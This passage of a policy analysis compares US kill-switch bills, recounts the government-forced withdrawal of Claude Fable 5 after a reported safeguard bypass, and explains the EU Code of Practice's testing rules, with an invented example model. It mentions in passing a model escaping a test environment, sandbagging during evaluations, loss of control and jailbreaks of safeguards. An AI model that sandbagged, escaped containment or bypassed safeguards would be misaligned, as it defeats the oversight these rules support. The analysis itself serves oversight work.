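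If the same company tried to obey but its switch failed, it might pay nothing. The bill excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tests its switch will not discover the defect until an emergency, and it would still have 30 days after that to correct it.

### Unreleased models, training runs and escaped tests

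Whether the bill covers unreleased models depends on what "such technology" means. If it refers to each model separately, a model used only by the company's own staff is outside the bill, because no third party has access to it. If it refers to the whole class of expensive AI systems, a company that sells one covered model must also be able to stop its unreleased ones. A laboratory that sells nothing is exempt on either reading. The sponsors wrote of incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue", which supports the narrower reading.

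A training run is even less likely to be covered. Stopping inference and cutting off users do not affect it, and an unfinished model may not yet have used $100 million of computing power. The Secretary could argue that the undefined duty to "shut down" a technology covers training, but a company could reasonably object that Congress would have mentioned training if it had meant to include it.

The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion makes sense because red teams deliberately provoke deception and sabotage, and developers would test less if each success exposed them to a federal order. But the Hugging Face breach began in a test. The bill defines red teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so the exclusion arguably ends once a model gets out of that environment. "Other structured testing" has no such condition, so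 a company could claim that exclusion for the whole episode. Limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment would protect honest testing and still cover the kind of breach that prompted the bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft on AI that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released with four colleagues in June. *A view from DC*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, noted that the draft relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over releases. The July bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) keeps the private auditors and adds emergency orders.

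The bill would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk before or at release, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to follow a published framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they do. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas California's SB 53 sets none.

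"Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, must also retain a federally licensed IVO, the same kind of private assessor as in California's SB 813. The IVO judges whether a company's promises are adequate, whereas the annual auditor checks whether the company kept them. The IVO can demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff, and its reports must disclose any material limit on that access. It reports at least every six months to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the developer cannot soften the findings first. But the developer chooses its IVO, and the requirement takes effect only a year after the government licenses the first IVO able to take a client.

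The emergency power covers cases that the Kill Switch Act does not. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. The bill sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An order could stop a training run or bar a category of users, and by default it would also apply to fine-tuned versions and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs.

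A provisional FRONTIER order would last at most 45 days and a final one at most 90, and each renewal would need a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. A company could go to court at once under the Kill Switch Act, but no court could review a provisional FRONTIER order until a final one followed, unless the company made a constitutional claim. Violating a FRONTIER order could cost up to $10 million a day, half the Kill Switch Act's maximum, but wilful violators could also go to prison for up to ten years.

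The FRONTIER Act counts any "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, with no exception for tests. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary by a non-lawyer, takes this to mean that every escape from a test environment would require a federal report within 72 hours. That reading seems right for a model that breaks into another company's systems, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a brief, harmless escape would be easier to dispute.

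However, the FRONTIER Act does not require developers to build a shutdown capability, so the Secretary might order a stop that a company could not carry out. The two bills would complement each other if Congress reconciled one clause of the FRONTIER Act with the Kill Switch Act. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that this clause would make the FRONTIER procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could use it to challenge a Kill Switch order based on the same danger.

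| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | SAFE AI Act, sponsors' announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Not required | Developer publishes its risk assessments by release | Developers show they have "done their homework" before wide use |
| Outside access | Federal checks after an order | Auditors for large developers, licensed IVOs for the largest | An outside check on companies' work |
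| Duty to build a switch | Yes | No | Not mentioned |
| Ground for an emergency order | An incident has occurred | Present or impending catastrophic risk | "Serious and immediate danger" |
| State laws | Not addressed | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports | States may go further |

### What states could still do

The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, an idea that had already brought Trahan "significant pushback", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July text covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting.

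That list does not include a duty to maintain a kill switch, so California could probably still require one. But it could not require an IVO to verify that the switch works, which is the most useful part of the state's November proposal. The bar on state laws would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. Developers could face less regulation during that year than before, depending on whether courts treated existing laws such as SB 53 as imposing "new" duties.

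The SAFE AI Act's sponsors take the opposite position. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, called the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. It would combine mandatory frameworks and incident reports with civil penalties and a targeted emergency power. The scope of that power will depend on the bill's wording, which the sponsors are still taking advice on.

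Senators were negotiating their own plan in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026). Two days after Stan's report, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders to ask for government safety standards and mandatory independent evaluation before both internal and public use. The coalition also urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026).

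### Whether a failed test can stop a release

Neither House bill would require a model to pass a test before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could publish an alarming result and release the model the same day.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objected to a plan that OpenAI put to Congress in June. OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the federal centre that tests models by agreement with developers, should have to evaluate the most capable ones before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argued that an evaluator without the power to refuse is only "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". The deadline weakens the rule further, because CAISI is more likely to miss it when it is busy. Khan suggested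 a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

Khan also gave the best argument for OpenAI's design: it keeps a single government censor from deciding whether a company can release its product. Mandatory evaluations and audits can also make it harder for start-ups to reach the frontier. Both concerns are real, but neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo a biological attack, so the case for a power to refuse release is strongest for the few models that might enable one.

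Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO cannot hold up a model's release, but it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary can then hold up the release. The release goes ahead unless the Secretary acts and shows that a catastrophe is imminent. A test showing that a model gives novices substantial uplift might not meet that standard.

Eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed mandatory testing for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Independent evaluators would see unredacted risk reports and the developer's most capable models, and would publish their own conclusions. One enforcement option would let an agency ban a developer's further releases if an evaluator found significant catastrophic risk or had too little time or access. A rushed evaluation would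 then count against the developer, the reverse of OpenAI's deadline rule. But these remedies follow a violation, so the first unsafe model might already be in use, and the agency could restrict it only "in extreme cases".

In December Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Executive Order 14,409, signed in June, had made such federal reviews voluntary. Microsoft also wants legislation to establish graduated powers in advance, from demands for more information up to limits on computing power. High-consequence systems, it proposes, should have a tested "safety brake" under external control. The paper's summary says test results must inform decisions about what may proceed, but this wording does not settle whether a failed test would automatically block a release.

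### The argument over a federal power, and where the bills stand

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act say it would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compared the switch to the brakes that allow cars to go fast, arguing that customers will trust developers who can stop their agents. The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though this doesn't settle who should be able to use the switch, or when.

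An official could abuse the power to order a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act defines lost control so loosely that a government in dispute with a company could use a minor malfunction to justify an order with no end date. Anthropic, which has been fighting the Pentagon in court, warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". It suggested that an agency might have to go to court for each remedy, treat equally capable models alike, and act only on listed violations. The FRONTIER Act's written findings and time limits also guard against abuse. A sound law would probably combine those limits with the Kill Switch Act's duty to build the switch and preserve the evidence.

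In an August interview republished as Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said Congress had to pass his bill "this year". Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pressing that same month for a committee to take up that act in September and add rules on containing models. HB9925 was referred to two House committees in July and was still listed as pending in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

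Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act has no bill text yet. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will control the committees from January, but any bill they pass will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

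## US pre-release testing and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Congress has not made pre-release testing mandatory, so the federal government can test models only with their developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with developers. An executive order of June 2026 added a second voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber abilities. Neither arrangement lets officials block a release. But ten days after President Trump signed the order, a Commerce Department action under export law took Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5, off the market.

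### What CAISI tests

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. The announcement did not include the results or the number of evaluations done before release.

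The agreements cover capabilities and risks that bear on national security. For capability tests, developers often supply versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. CAISI also tests the safeguards themselves. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI found ways around Anthropic's protections in earlier work with the company, and that Anthropic then fixed them.

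If a model tests badly, CAISI can warn the developer and inform other agencies, but it cannot require a change or delay or block a release, so any fix is voluntary. Publishing the result would put some pressure on the developer, but in June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI had not resumed them by November. Outsiders therefore learn about a model's results mostly from its developer, which can choose what to disclose.

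### Executive Order 14,409

The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of concern that the executive order would hurt American competitiveness. The final version, signed on 2 June, cut the government's review period from a proposed 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to build the scheme. They had to develop classified tests of cyber ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted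 partners", whom the two sides choose together. These partners use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure before its public release. The 30 days end when the partners get access, so the public release could come considerably later.

The order is narrower than CAISI's agreements in one respect, because its threshold measures only cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be "covered", and any federal testing of its biological risks would depend on the agreements.

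Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. The clause does not stop officials from imposing such a requirement if they find the power to do so in another law, although press reports have described it as a ban.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both versions of its new model on Tuesday 9 June, before the agencies had finished designing the scheme. It gave the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, and released Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal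 jailbreak, a single method that unlocks most of what the safeguards should block. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had shown a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take the call seriously. At least five other companies also contacted them that evening or the next morning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's statement give the following sequence for Friday 12 June, in Washington time:

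- **Early in the day:** Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success.
- **1 pm:** The government telephoned and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but no details, according to a source at Anthropic.
- **5:21 pm:** Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.
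- **About 10 pm:** Users lost access to Fable 5.

The 90-minute deadline was given by telephone and passed with the models still available. The letter took effect immediately, so the company legally had no time to prepare. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter also threatened criminal charges. Access ended less than five hours after the letter arrived, which is quick for a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people. The argument over the bypass had already taken up most of the day, though withdrawing the models would have delayed any criminals exploiting it more than arguing did.

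Anthropic ended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address gives a rough location, but the export control also covered foreign citizens living in the United States, and an American company's account may be used by foreign staff. Anthropic's older models stayed online, but developers found automated work frozen partway through a task, and some companies hurried to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *Scoop* of 27 June 2026.

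### How serious was the bypass?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the safeguards could fail in a way that made a cyber weapon usable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated.

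Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the results were trivial. On the night of the withdrawal, it said it had seen the method reveal only a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the company gave the same tasks to weaker models, several found the same flaws. All eight it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer of Kimi, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and called the government's response "way out of line" with its contents.

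The comparison with weaker models is Anthropic's best evidence. If the comparison is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from models nobody had proposed to withdraw. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but other researchers can repeat it. The comparison doesn't fully answer the government, because officials also had to consider what a more determined attacker might get from the same weakness. That risk could justify a short pause while someone checked, and Anthropic might have avoided the order by agreeing to one. It less clearly justifies a worldwide licence requirement with no stated end.

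Anthropic also argued that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases, since every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. This argument is persuasive. A rule for emergency withdrawal has to depend on how severe a bypass is, and in June the industry and the government had no agreed way to measure severity.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a system for scoring the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a bypass on four points: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily someone could find the method. Amazon's finding would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are right. For the most severe cases, the company promises to start countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity,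 but it does not promise to withdraw the model.

### Export law as a kill switch

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a single company to get a licence for certain exports. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods and technology from military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

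The second ground does not obviously support a ban on every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. More basically, using a hosted model may not be an export, because the weights stay on the developer's servers and the user receives only the model's answers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

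Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, nevertheless found the government's position plausible. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, published after the letter became public, objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The essay suggests that Commerce could instead cite distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the department has previously said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

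Even if the order was lawful, it was poorly suited to the danger. Export law restricts access by nationality, but anyone who knew the method could use the bypass. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users, it could have complied by cutting them off while leaving the weakness open to American criminals. The order also shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have helped repair the safeguards. Because Anthropic could not cut off only foreign users, it withdrew the model for everyone, which was more effective against the stated threat but did much more harm to ordinary users.

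A better selective measure would have restricted a type of request. Fable 5's classifiers already blocked some requests about cybersecurity, so Anthropic could perhaps have widened that block for a few days and kept the rest of the service running. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to suspend a "pattern of use", which fits such a measure fairly well. Export law grants or refuses access to a technology as a whole, so it gave the department no obvious way to ask for a block on one type of request.

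Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The government could therefore act within a day of Amazon's call, but no agency had to test the bypass first or compare it with what other models could do.

### How service resumed

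The directive did not say what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back. For two weeks the company negotiated with the government and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure covers a single known method and doesn't measure how well the safeguards would resist a new one. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

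On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick found appropriate safeguards in place but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The partial return worked because it granted access by organisation, which Anthropic could check. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there.

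CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, government experts thought well of the old safeguards, whose weakness had supposedly justified the withdrawal. CAISI was not publishing reports by then, so the public has only Anthropic's account.

Anthropic also committed to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments go well beyond repairing the weakness that Amazon found. Steptoe, a law firm, describes such commitments as conditions of Fable's return, while Anthropic presents them as part of a collaboration already under way.

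Perez sees something useful in how service resumed. Access returned in stages and after evidence of a repair, a step that most laws on stopping AI systems omit. But the department worked out the stages as it went. Without a published standard, Anthropic could not know when it had done enough, and its customers could not tell whether to wait or rebuild their products around another model. Anthropic had accepted from the first day that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it did so through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

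### GPT-5.6: a delay by request

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source in the article explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

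OpenAI agreed, and opened a limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners had access and that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government was approving them "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July.

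Delaying GPT-5.6 was a much less disruptive way to handle an uncertain risk than withdrawing Claude Fable 5. The public did not yet have GPT-5.6, so nobody lost a service they relied on, and testers could work while access was limited. OpenAI had also been discussing the release with officials since before the action against Anthropic. The comparison suggests that officials should raise concerns before launch whenever they can. However, a similar delay could not have addressed a weakness that was discovered only after release, as Fable's was.

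Anthropic was also complying with a directive, whereas OpenAI was legally free to refuse. When Axios reported on 8 July 2026 that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models. This was legally correct, but in June an administration official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor that turned down an informal request, so it is doubtful that its agreement was fully voluntary. Shortly after the letter to Anthropic, one person familiar with the matter had told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not defy the White House.

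### The framework since August

Both companies asked the administration for a settled process, which the executive order had promised by the start of August. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete. It then decided to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had not released the text by 10 September.

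Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the cyber tests would help developers train their models to pass them and might help attackers. It is less clear why the government should withhold the procedure, such as how long a review lasts, who sees the results and how a company can contest them. Anthropic and its customers had no guidance on these points in June.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the government keeps the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The paper also calls for public criteria for choosing trusted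 partners, who gain a commercial advantage from early access as well as a chance to repair their systems.

CAISI's independence has also come into question. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader. Closer contact with the White House might help a test result reach someone with the authority to act on it, but it could also expose the testers to pressure from an administration that has been in open conflict with one of the companies they test.

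## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. American officials have no comparable power unless export law gives them one. The Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to test them for serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can do so. By early December the Commission had asked developers many questions but had not ordered any model off the market.

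### A binding law and a voluntary code

Article 55 of the Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. These companies must evaluate each model, including by adversarial testing (red teaming), reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

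The Act leaves most of the detail on methods to the Code's Safety and Security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest guide yet to the testing and security that the EU expects of frontier developers. Independent experts drafted the Code over nine months, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

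Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, but the Act still applies to any Meta model with systemic risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the chapter's full text and a statement by the experts who led the drafting. The experts had assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or concentrate on the frontier.

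The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Finding the risks and testing for them

A signatory to the Code first writes a framework for assessing and limiting systemic risk. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, and then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. During development, the signatory runs lighter, often automated tests at trigger points it chooses. It carries out a full assessment before release and repeats it whenever the model or its use changes enough to undermine the original conclusions.

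METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document could look like for a hypothetical developer. In its November revision, METR suggested running the lighter tests each time effective computing power doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before new teams or tools get access to the model.

Every signatory of the Code has to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For weapons and cyberattacks, signatories consider whether the model could significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the harm they could do. The biological risk covers help with designing, acquiring or using a weapon. The cyber risk includes finding software flaws automatically and running attacks on a larger scale.

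The signatory then writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, which determine whom the testers have to imitate. A scenario about a lone novice requires different tests from one about a skilled criminal group, and a developer that considers only weak attackers will get reassuring results. The Code calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, but lets the signatory decide both.

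The next step is model evaluation, which can include question sets, practical tasks, red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people. The Code expects testers to elicit the model's full ability. They may need to fine-tune the model, improve their prompts, or give it more tools and computing time. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. At a minimum, their elicitation must match what the attackers in the scenario could do and how customers will use the product. A company therefore can't test a model only as a plain chatbot and then sell it as an agent with web access and a code editor.

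Good elicitation takes time and money. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks and methods. Under the Code, testers should also get enough computing power and, where possible, a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compares the practices of eight developers with this part of the Code. These included flexible limits on how long a model could work in cyber tests, and weapons tests that gave a model five attempts at a question.

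Testers also attack the safeguards, for example with jailbreaks or by fine-tuning the model. How deeply they test each safeguard depends on how much the signatory is relying on it. If a model could help someone make a pathogen and a classifier is the only safeguard against this, the classifier needs far more testing than it would on a model with little ability in biology. The signatory also has to estimate how likely a safeguard is to become less effective later.

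### Outside evaluators and two exceptions

Both the company's own staff and independent external evaluators should test the model. To count as independent, the evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or in their management. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. They evaluate the model, which is narrower than auditing the company.

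A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of the risk in question, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no other change that would make the new model materially more dangerous. This exception is sensible for a cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested.

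The rules for choosing a reference model are less reassuring. A model that went on sale before the Code was published can serve as one without having gone through the Code's full assessment, if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer might also compare each new model only with the one before it, so that many small increases in ability add up without an outside evaluation. The wide safety margin the Code calls for in such comparisons reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

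The other exception applies when a signatory cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. It can then go ahead without them, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of auditors like the one California's legislators worried about in 2025 would therefore weaken the evidence for a release under the EU's Code, but would not stop it.

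After release, the signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

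For biological and cyber risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The signatory decides where each tier begins and which safeguards it requires.

In METR's August 2025 draft, a model reaches the biological and chemical tier if its guidance significantly raises a non-expert's chance of developing, acquiring or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Since nobody can test that directly, METR relies on written tests and presumes that a model is in the tier if it scores about as well as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had already adopted precautions. A model reaches the cyber tier if it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

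Before releasing a model in either tier, METR's hypothetical developer would set up identity checks for users who want the dangerous capabilities, monitoring for misuse, and filters for harmful answers. For biology, it would also need thousands of hours of red teaming that found no universal jailbreak, and it would not publish the weights.

METR stressed that the Code does not prescribe these tiers. In November it said that it did not believe its example document reduced risks to acceptable levels, and that the document might not fully comply with the Code. The AI Office needs to judge the substance of each framework as well as its completeness, because an experienced evaluator can write a document around the Code's requirements and still doubt that it would keep people safe.

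The signatory must add a safety margin when it compares its results with the tiers. The margin should allow for tests that underestimate the model's abilities, later improvements in those abilities, and safeguards that fail. The Code does not set the size of the margin.

The model report is the last document before release. It must justify the decision to proceed, describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and compare the risks with and without safeguards. It must also include all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

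The signatory must write the report before release, but it only has to give the AI Office access by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the signatory promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The Code sets aside no time for the AI Office to review the report and object before the model goes on the market.

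### A hypothetical model

Suppose a company that has adopted METR's tiers plans to sell Alder, a closed model that works as a research and coding agent. All the figures below are invented.

Its biological scenario is a person with some university training who wants to make a known pathogen. Its cyber scenario is a small criminal group attacking hospital networks. The testers give Alder hacking software because the criminals would have it, and web access because customers will have it. They test a version of Alder that doesn't refuse requests.

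After five weeks, Alder matches the older models on written biology tests, so it is in the biological tier. It succeeds in 42% of the eight-hour hacking challenges, below the 50% mark, but that score rose from 30% in the last week after the testers improved its tools, and it might rise further. The company applies a margin of ten percentage points, which puts Alder in the cyber tier as well. With a five-point margin, Alder would have stayed below that tier, and the company would not have needed the extra safeguards.

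The company adds classifiers, identity checks and monitoring. On their sixth day, outside evaluators find a universal jailbreak that defeats the biology classifier. The company concludes the risk is unacceptable, postpones the launch, retrains the classifier and repeats the assessment. This time the evaluators find only narrow bypasses. They ask for two more weeks, but the company decides the evidence is sufficient and releases Alder.

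The model report reaches the AI Office on the morning of the launch. Officials may agree that two more weeks would have been excessive. If they disagree, they will have to use the Act's enforcement powers against Alder after it has gone on sale and people have begun to rely on it.

### Who can stop a model

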